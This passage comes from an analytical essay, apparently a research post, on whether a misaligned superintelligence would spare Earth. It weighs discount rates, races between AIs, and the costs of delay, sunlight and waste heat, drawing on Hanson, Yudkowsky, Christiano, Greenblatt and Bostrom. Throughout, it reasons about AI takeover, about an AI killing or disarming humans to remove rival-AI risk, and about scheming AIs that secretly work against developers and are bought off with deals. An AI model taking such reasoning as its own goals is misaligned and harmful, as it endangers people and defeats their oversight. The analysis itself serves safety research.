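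Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what self-interested players would do at different discount factors. At γ = 0.95 per round, these players keep the reserve at least half full even under scarcity, while at γ = 0.90 they deplete it about as badly as the worst of the models. The researchers conclude that the models behaved like impatient optimisers. This comparison is better than observing depletion alone because the calculated players are also rivals, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the difference.

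But a round is one day, and a discount factor of 0.95 a day is a discount rate of about 1,900% a year. An agent that discounted more heavily than that would hardly care about next month. The models seem more likely to have failed to plan than to have had such extreme preferences.

### Selection at the frontier

Rivalry could also affect which agents exist. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson considered settlers who spread from star to star in small probes called seeds. A seed lands, builds up an industry, and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. If settlers differ in what they value and pass their values on, those who move fastest will eventually make up the whole frontier.

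Suppose one group saves half of each star's resources and travels at 50% of the speed of light, in hops of ten light-years. A second group spends everything on better probes and travels 1% faster. After 1,000 light-years, the second group is 20 years ahead, the time it takes to make one hop. From then on, every star the first group reaches already belongs to the second.

According to Hanson, growth at each star at the very front only just makes up for losses on the way, so on average one of the seeds launched from a star survives to settle another. Settlers would also put a lot of resources into making seeds tougher. If the risk per light-year is constant, a million seeds that are twice as tough are as effective as a trillion ordinary ones.

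Hanson finds that these settlers would have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the moving frontier. They would value a descendant at the frontier in a million years as much as one there today. But they would put little value on anything left behind, so they would not save a planet for later. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers would use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore projects that take too long, such as taking a star apart.

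Hanson also finds that settlers should launch only once growth at their current star has begun to slow. If seeds have a constant risk of loss per light-year, this holds for the first settlers too, so they would build up in the solar system before leaving in large numbers. Competition for distant stars would therefore increase early demand for nearby matter. Hanson (2008) later argued that frontier behaviour depends on how strongly settlers coordinate.

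### Why the fire might not spread

Armstrong and Sandberg object that Hanson's model needs many generations of settlers, whereas their direct launches need only two or three. Suppose one settler in a million starts with a wasteful trait that makes its carriers leave 10% more descendants per generation than other settlers. After two generations, about 1.2 settlers in a million would have the trait. Carriers would need about 145 generations to equal the others in number.

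This is a good reply to the claim that values would drift towards waste, but it doesn't rule out a race between groups whose values differ from the start. Sandberg examines such races and finds that if two groups start from the same place with mature technology, the one with more resources can send faster probes to the same targets and win them all, provided it knows the other's plans.

The weaker group in a race to a distant target may arrive first if it gathers nearby resources before leaving. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. The other would need 361 years if it left immediately, but can arrive in 214 if it first collects the resources of nearby stars. This assumes that stars are spread evenly through space and that the group can use them as soon as it arrives. If it needed 40 years to develop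 each new star, it would probably lose a race this short. Over longer distances, the time spent gathering matters less. For a target a billion light-years away, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the probe's speed by more than about a billionth of the speed of light.

Sandberg doubts that such races would consume much of the universe. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and saves only 0.9% of the travel time. Dust and heating eventually limit a probe's speed, however much fuel is available. A group could still waste a great deal by sending huge numbers of risky probes in the hope that one gets through first.

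Another reply is that, even if there are many generations, carrying other values would barely slow a probe. A probe already needs an enormous amount of data to navigate and build factories. An instruction to create happy lives once the race is over might add a billionth to that data and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, the probe would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind. That gap would eventually decide the race in an endless universe, but the reachable universe is finite. Settlers with any goal could therefore expand as fast as possible until the frontier closes and then use what remains as they like. Error-correcting copies would make their values far less likely to mutate than those of living things.

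This reply seems strong, but it works only for extremely patient settlers, who have to put off what they want for as long as the race lasts, possibly billions of years. A settler with a discount rate of 0.001% a year would be tempted to stop and enjoy its first star. So competition favours patient settlers, even if it doesn't favour those with wasteful goals.

### Alien rivals

In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors published a model of what they call grabby aliens, civilisations that expand at a steady speed, change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model helps explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history, because later species would find most places already taken. It also suggests that grabby aliens expand quickly, probably at more than half the speed of light. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see some of their huge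 territories, whereas fast ones would arrive soon after their light, leaving little time to see them first. Hanson and his co-authors estimate that such a civilisation arises about once per million galaxies, and that our descendants might meet one in roughly a billion years.

Distant rivals hardly change the timing for most agents. Suppose two civilisations expand towards each other at the same speed and will meet in a billion years. If one starts a year later, the final border moves towards it by half a year's travel, so it loses about 1.5 billionths of its territory. That is about seven times the yearly loss from the expansion of space, but far too small to matter unless the agent's discount rate is close to zero. Even an extremely patient agent would lose only about 45 billionths of its territory by spending 30 years building industry first.

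The possibility of aliens could still affect what an agent takes. Armstrong and Sandberg describe civilisations that would be happy to leave the universe empty but fear that someone else will use its resources against them. Claiming territory takes few resources, and every civilisation can reason in the same way, so each has a motive to claim it first. A government might also send "police probes" to other galaxies to stop its own dissidents from escaping there, and these could sit quietly for billions of years. This kind of rivalry leads an agent to take a great deal of resources but use very little of them.

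### When patient owners win

In settled economies, competition tends to favour patience. Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if people discounted at different rates, society would end up with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". In 1980, Robert Becker proved a version of this for a model in which households earn wages and can save but can't borrow. In the model's long-run steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital.

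With η = 1, an owner's wealth grows at g − δ, the return on investment minus the owner's discount rate. Suppose a patient agent that discounts at 0.1% a year starts with 1% of all capital, and an impatient agent has the rest. The patient agent catches up in about 67 years if its rival discounts at 7%, and in about 510 years if its rival discounts at 1%. These times don't depend on the return on investment, because it adds equally to both agents' growth. If both agents have η = 0 and discount rates below g, the patient agent doesn't gain on its rival while growth lasts, because both reinvest everything.

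This kind of selection works only if property is secure. If an impatient neighbour can take the saver's capital, saving mostly helps the neighbour. The saver can pay for some protection. A patient agent that spends 2% of its capital a year on guards still grows faster than a rival that discounts at 7% and spends nothing on defence. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of people harvesting a renewable resource. Those who limited their harvest could survive alongside those who didn't, or even outcompete them, if they protected their shared resource as a group.

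Selection should favor speed while there are unclaimed resources that the first arrival can keep, especially if settlers make many short hops and nobody can make rules for all of them. It should favor patience where borders are secure, and would continue to do so even after growth ended. For example, if two owners with an η of 1 live off fixed stores, the one that discounts at 0.1% a year still has 37% of its store after 1,000 years, while the one that discounts at 1% has less than 0.005%.

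Rivals would compete for the Earth at the start, when borders were least secure and every competitor needed nearby matter to grow. Even if a patient agent would have left the planet alone for a million years without rivals, it might then take it within decades.

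## What it would cost an agent to leave the Earth alone

An agent that had beaten every rival would still have something to gain from the Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. As in the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, such an AI would take both the energy in living things and the far greater energy of the Sun, as long as collecting each one yielded more than it used up. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day.

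That figure seems about right for land. Burning all life on Earth would release roughly 2 × 10^22 joules, enough to run today's human economy for about 30 years. A complete swarm of collectors would collect that much energy from the Sun in about 50 microseconds, so living things are useful as fuel only to an agent early in its growth. But an agent that ignored the biosphere could still freeze it by surrounding the Sun. Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so the first would have a reason to get rid of them.

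Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. He thought that sparing them would mainly slow the AI down, since growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Because the AI would lose so little, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether it spared people. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on many goals, such as preserving the environment or even treating fictional characters well.

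### The price of a delay

Suppose an agent pauses for D years, gains nothing in the meantime, and then carries on as planned. Everything it wants arrives D years late, which multiplies its value by e^(−δD). The reachable universe also shrinks by a factor of e^(−ℓD), where ℓ is the loss rate of about 2 × 10^−10 a year that follows from Ord's figures. So the agent loses a share of

1 − e^(−(δ+ℓ)D),

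which is close to (δ + ℓ)D when the result is small.

| Discount rate | Share lost by waiting a month | Share lost by waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 0.001% a year | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% a year | 0.08% | 1% |
| 7% a year | 0.6% | 6.8% |

Christiano's range is right for an agent that doesn't discount the future. For an agent that does, a month's delay reduces the future's value by less than a billionth only if the discount rate is below about 1 in 85 million per year. The loss is one part in a million at an annual rate of 0.0012%, and one part in 12,000 at 0.1%, the rate Stern used for the background risk of human extinction.

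If the discount rate comes from hazard, the loss from a delay depends on the hazard during that delay. An agent might expect to be perfectly safe once it has spread to a hundred stars, but a pause before then keeps it in danger for longer. If it faces a 1% yearly risk of destruction when it pauses, a month's wait reduces the expected value of its future by 0.08%, however safe it would be later. A patient agent therefore has reason to put off any kindness that requires a sacrifice until its position is secure.

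The agent's growth rate doesn't appear in the formula because a pause delays every later step by the same amount. The growth rate does matter if the agent has a fixed deadline and will still be growing at that point. In that case, if its machines double every year, a month's pause reduces its final output by about 6%.

Growth also matters in a race. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every year, and each keeps the share of the total it has when the race ends. If one pauses for a month, its share falls from 50% to 48.6%, a loss more than a billion times larger than a lone patient agent would suffer. If they double every month, the same pause leaves it with a third of the total. A few days of extra speed can therefore benefit one AI greatly, even though they bring little benefit to AIs as a group. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to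 die after an AI takeover.

### Sunlight, heat and matter

Besides the delay, the agent gives up whatever the Earth goes on using. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculated that the Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output. He was answering people who believe, much as Schmidhuber does, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can afford to.

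Several commenters objected that Arnault gives money to charity, about $100 million according to one. But he gives it to causes he chose. Yudkowsky claims only that a low price is not in itself a reason to buy, and this seems right.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could pay for the sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. It doesn't follow that people could use the Earth's sunlight to make anything that a superintelligence would value more than the sunlight itself. When cars replaced horses, horses could still do some work, but for many of them that work was worth less than their feed.

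The gap in the swarm may need to be larger than Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10^−10 of its area, because the Earth moves. *Welfare Biology and AI* calculates that collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have to stay out of a thin band all the way round to avoid ever crossing the line between the Sun and the Earth. This band covers about 4 × 10^−5 of the swarm, which is 1 part in 25,000, not a hundred-thousandth as the post states. That is nearly 100,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. If the collectors could steer out of the way as the Earth passed, the gap would shrink back to about 5 × 10^−10.

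Both of these figures are based on treating the Sun as a point. From the Earth, the Sun is a disc half a degree wide, and a collector in front of any part of it blocks some light. To keep the whole disc visible, the gap would have to be about 860,000 km across at Mercury's distance, instead of about 5,000 km. A moving gap of that size would take up about 1/73,000 of the swarm, and a fixed band of that width would take up 0.7%. But most of the light passing through would miss the Earth, so the agent could catch it with more collectors farther out. The agent would then need extra equipment, but the share of energy it lost would be little more than Yudkowsky's fraction.

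Heat is a bigger problem than shade. The swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's design turns about two thirds of the sunlight into waste heat. If it radiated this heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would absorb about as much waste heat as it now absorbs sunlight. If the Earth also received its normal sunlight, its surface would warm by roughly 55°C. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) found that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar cells at suitable operating temperatures only if the sphere lay outside the Earth's orbit. A partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun could generate 4% of the Sun's power while warming the Earth by less than 3°C.

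Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would deliver about a third of the Sun's power. If the agent had to settle for 4% of the Sun's power to spare the Earth, it would lose nearly nine tenths of what the swarm could deliver. It could probably do much better with a shield that lets visible light through and reflects heat. The shield could sit 1.5 million km from the Earth, where the gravity of the Earth and the Sun would help hold it in position. It would need to be about 1.3 million km across to cover the swarm as seen from the Earth, which is about 1/34,000 of the swarm's area. That fraction is far larger than Yudkowsky's, but smaller than the fraction of value an agent that discounts at 1% a year would lose from a month's delay.

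The Earth's matter looks more valuable than its sunlight. The planet has about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets, but about half the mass of the rocky ones, which are the easiest source of metal. But heat limits how fast an agent could extract it. If dismantling the Earth took 25,000 years, an agent that discounts at 1% a year would value the whole project as much as getting 0.4% of the planet immediately, which is about a third of the Moon's mass. An impatient agent would therefore lose little by giving up the Earth's interior, but more by giving up the surface, where the first mines and factories are.

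### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates how many people would die if AIs working against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He expects about half of all people to die on average and gives human extinction a chance of about 25%.

Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to accept this delay. The motive might come from its own preferences or from other powerful beings, such as aliens it meets later, who would reward it for keeping humans alive. He adds that a slight motive might not be enough if the AI is so impatient that a month's delay loses it much more than one part in a million, if it is caught in an industrial race, or if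 it never gets round to such a small priority. He concludes that industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity and a 15% chance of killing everyone. He attributes the rest of the danger mostly to AIs that kill people to win or keep power, and a little to AIs that want people dead.

The one-in-a-million threshold corresponds to a discount rate of 0.0012% a year. By that standard, an agent with a 0.1% yearly risk of destruction counts as impatient, so this exception may cover many agents that we wouldn't ordinarily call impatient.

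In a later comment, Greenblatt was slightly more pessimistic. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about keeping people alive, for its own sake, to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on it. An agent with exactly that budget could accept a six-month delay if it did not discount the future. It could accept a one-month delay only if its discount rate were below about one in a billion a year, about a thousand times lower than the one-in-a-million line. An agent willing to spend a thousandth of its resources could accept a one-month delay at any rate up to about 1.2% a year. Whether an agent would accept a delay therefore depends on both how much it cares and how patient it is.

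A reward from aliens would motivate only the most patient agents. If the first meeting is a billion years away, even an agent that discounts at one part in a billion a year would value the reward at 37% of what it would be worth today. At 0.001% a year, a reward only a million years away would be worth about 1/22,000 of its present value. Greenblatt also counts bargains with distant agents that the AI could predict but never contact, which might not involve the same wait.

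The one-month estimate depends on how the AI organises its expansion. Greenblatt suggests that it could grow at full speed until it could build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. This seems feasible if it starts early enough. With industry doubling every year, waste heat would take about nine years to warm the Earth by 7°C, and by then the AI would have hundreds of times today's industrial capacity. Housing eight billion people might then be a small job, though getting them all into shelters within a month would still mean moving about 270 million a day.

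People could survive this way and still lose the oceans, the forests and everything else outside the shelters. Greenblatt thinks that sparing the Earth, by doing more of the growth in space, would delay an AI by less than three years and probably by less than one. That estimate may be too low if industry doubles only once a year. *Welfare Biology and AI* estimates that waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would warm it by about 0.7°C. An AI that stopped at that level would give up the last six or seven doublings it could have had on the ground. If growth in space had to make up for all of them, the delay could be six or seven years if industry doubled every year, or about six or seven months if it doubled every month.

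| Discount rate | Share lost by a delay of six and a half years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 770 million |
| 0.001% a year | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1% a year | 6% |
| 7% a year | 37% |

An agent that does not discount the future could therefore spare the whole planet by giving up about a billionth of its resources, even on the slow schedule, while an agent that discounts at 7% would have to give up more than a third of everything it expected.

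### A share of everything or an extra galaxy

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected to treating a billionth as a small loss. If saving the Earth means giving up one galaxy, the agent loses something like a hundred billion suns, however many other galaxies it has. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight preference, whereas he had in mind an agent that cares enough to set aside a billionth of its resources, even after learning how rich it is. Both kinds of caring are easy to write down. Let R be the present value of the agent's resources, measured in solar systems, and let L be 1 if the living Earth survives and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with linear preferences might maximise

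R + kL.

It spares the Earth if k, the value it puts on the living planet, is greater than the number of solar systems it would lose. An agent with share-based preferences might instead maximise

ln R + sL.

Suppose an agent's utility is ln R, where R is its resources, plus s if it spares the Earth. Losing a small share c of its resources lowers ln R by about c, so the agent spares the Earth whenever s is greater than c, regardless of how large R is.

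The table shows how much an agent loses from a month's delay, in both forms, if its probes travel at half the speed of light. The last column multiplies the share lost by the total value of the stars, which comes from the break-even formula. For an agent that doesn't discount, the column instead uses the roughly 10^20 stars that probes could reach at that speed.

| Discount rate | Price as a share of everything | Price in solar systems |
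|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 60 billion | 2 billion |
| 0.1% a year | 1 in 12,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% a year | 1 in 1,200 | 10 |
| 7% a year | 1 in 170 | 0.2 |

An impatient agent loses a larger share of what it values by waiting, but a smaller absolute amount. Distant stars are worth almost nothing to it, so it values much less in total. Greenblatt's exception for impatient agents therefore applies to share-based preferences. If an agent's preferences are linear, impatience makes a fixed amount of concern for people more likely to be enough. Even then, an agent that discounts at 7% would have to value the living Earth a fifth as much as the entire solar system, so slight concern would not be enough.

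Greenblatt argues that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy, so some minds clearly care about more than the total amount of matter they control. His critics reply that this is a quirk of human minds that training might not reproduce in an AI. One critic called it especially unlikely in a superintelligence, because ignoring such large amounts in general would badly damage its abilities. This last argument seems too strong, because an agent can count galaxies accurately and still refuse to trade certain things for them.

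A more serious difficulty is that an agent might care slightly about many things besides people. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault handed out $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that. An agent with a trillion minor concerns of equal weight could give each at most a trillionth of its resources, which is less than even a perfectly patient agent would lose from a month's delay. However, humans already exist, and the agent has to decide what happens to them, while it would never have to consider most other possible uses of its resources.

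The agent might also care about people in a way that does them no good. Soares accepts that an AI could well care a little about something resembling humans, but expects it to build an improved imitation rather than keep the originals. The AI could also scan people's brains and store the scans. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people only as running computer copies might use a trillionth of the AI's resources, and he doesn't count this as death if they would accept it on reflection. But he says scanning would also cause a delay, so it may save little compared with shelters.

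A patient agent would give up far less by leaving people some space than by waiting for them. Giving humanity a star of its own in a few decades would mean giving up one star, whereas a month's delay now would lose the agent the equivalent of two billion. An agent with a weak linear preference for human survival might therefore refuse to slow down for people but willingly give them a star if they survived.

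Whether an AI would leave the Earth alone depends on its goals, even though doing so would require giving up few resources. Yudkowsky is right that an indifferent agent would refuse to give up even that little. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about the 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies need to live, about 2 parts in 10^15 of the Sun's output. Christiano is right that a very patient agent with even slight share-based concern would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what goals training will produce, which can't be inferred from the size of the universe or the agent's discount rate.

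### Why impatience can make a deal easier

An agent compares taking the Earth with its other plans only if it could take the Earth. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from power it would get later and has more reason to accept an offer from people now.

*Making deals with early schemers* proposes that developers pay an early schemer to reveal its true aims and cooperate. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers. An early schemer is still too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over, and it should expect more capable successors to replace it. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that the payment could be money or computing power. An AI that could already take over would probably refuse.

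Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over in 20 years and gets nothing if it fails. Its developers offer it a certain payment one year from now. If it values resources linearly, it should accept any payment larger than

0.1 × e^(−19δ)

of what a successful takeover would bring. It will accept much less if extra resources bring it less and less benefit. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs to be like this, so that they would, for example, choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The last column assumes that an AI needs four times the resources to be twice as satisfied.

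| Discount rate | Smallest acceptable payment, linear | Smallest acceptable payment, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1% a year | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| 7% a year | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| 20% a year | 0.2% | 0.0005% |

A patient AI with linear preferences is the hardest to satisfy. It would want a tenth of everything a takeover could bring, perhaps including other galaxies, and people today can only promise that. The AI would have to trust their successors to keep the promise for an extremely long time. An impatient AI wants its share soon, so it needs much less trust.

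Impatience helps less if the takeover would be quick. If it needs only two years, the AI that discounts at 7% would still demand 9.3% in the linear case. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may also be more willing to gamble, since it loses little if the gamble fails. Developers would want to make such an AI an offer before it found a plan it could carry out quickly.

Impatience makes an AI easier to buy off while it is weak, but it makes a share-based AI less willing to slow down for people once it is strong.

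### Why patience favours safety over speed

An agent with no discount rate is not necessarily in a desperate hurry, even though it loses galaxies every year. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered the argument for hurrying from the point of view of someone who wants as many happy lives as possible. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, a region of about 10^13 stars that includes the Milky Way, could support so many simulated people that every second of delay in settling it loses more than 10^29 potential lives. If all the people were biological, the loss would still be over 10^13 lives a second.

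Bostrom concludes, however, that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas a disaster loses all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) also rejects rushing, because the share lost each year is so small.

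The delay formula gives similar results and extends them to agents that discount the future. An agent that is otherwise likely to succeed should accept a delay of at most about 0.01/(δ + ℓ) years to gain one percentage point of safety.

| Discount rate | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point of safety |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 million years |
| 0.001% a year | 1,000 years |
| 1% a year | 1 year |
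| 7% a year | 52 days |

Bostrom says that his view of the waste is compatible with some discounting. The table suggests that the priority of safety over speed is too, but that discounting weakens it quickly. He also notes that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to hurry, because those people may die of old age before they benefit. An AI whose goal depended on something perishable would face the same trade-off.

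The argument also applies to an AI that wants paperclips rather than happy lives. If it didn't discount the future, it should accept a long delay to make success more certain. This helps people insofar as the AI would be in no rush to strip the Earth, but it would also take very small threats seriously. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of failure would be worth a delay of 5,000 years, and leaving people alive would be worse for the agent than a month's pause if it added more than a 1 in 60 billion chance of losing everything.

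This strengthens Soares's point that people might build a rival superintelligence. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. But for a perfectly patient agent, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is about 60 times as bad as a month's delay, so the remaining danger from people could be a stronger reason to kill them than the resources they use.

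Soares thinks killing people would be easier than building a monitoring system that they could never outwit. Carl Shulman, another researcher, answered that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that this would not take many more resources than keeping the person alive. Guards also seem more practical for a patient agent, which can spend centuries testing them, than for an impatient one. Killing everyone is also risky, because a failed attempt could provoke resistance while people could still fight back. Greenblatt notes that sparing people may help an AI keep human allies during a takeover.

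A patient agent therefore has a strong reason to take away people's ability to build advanced computers and weapons, even if it cares enough about them to keep them alive. Whether it also has a reason to kill them depends on whether guarding them would be more dangerous to it than trying to kill them.
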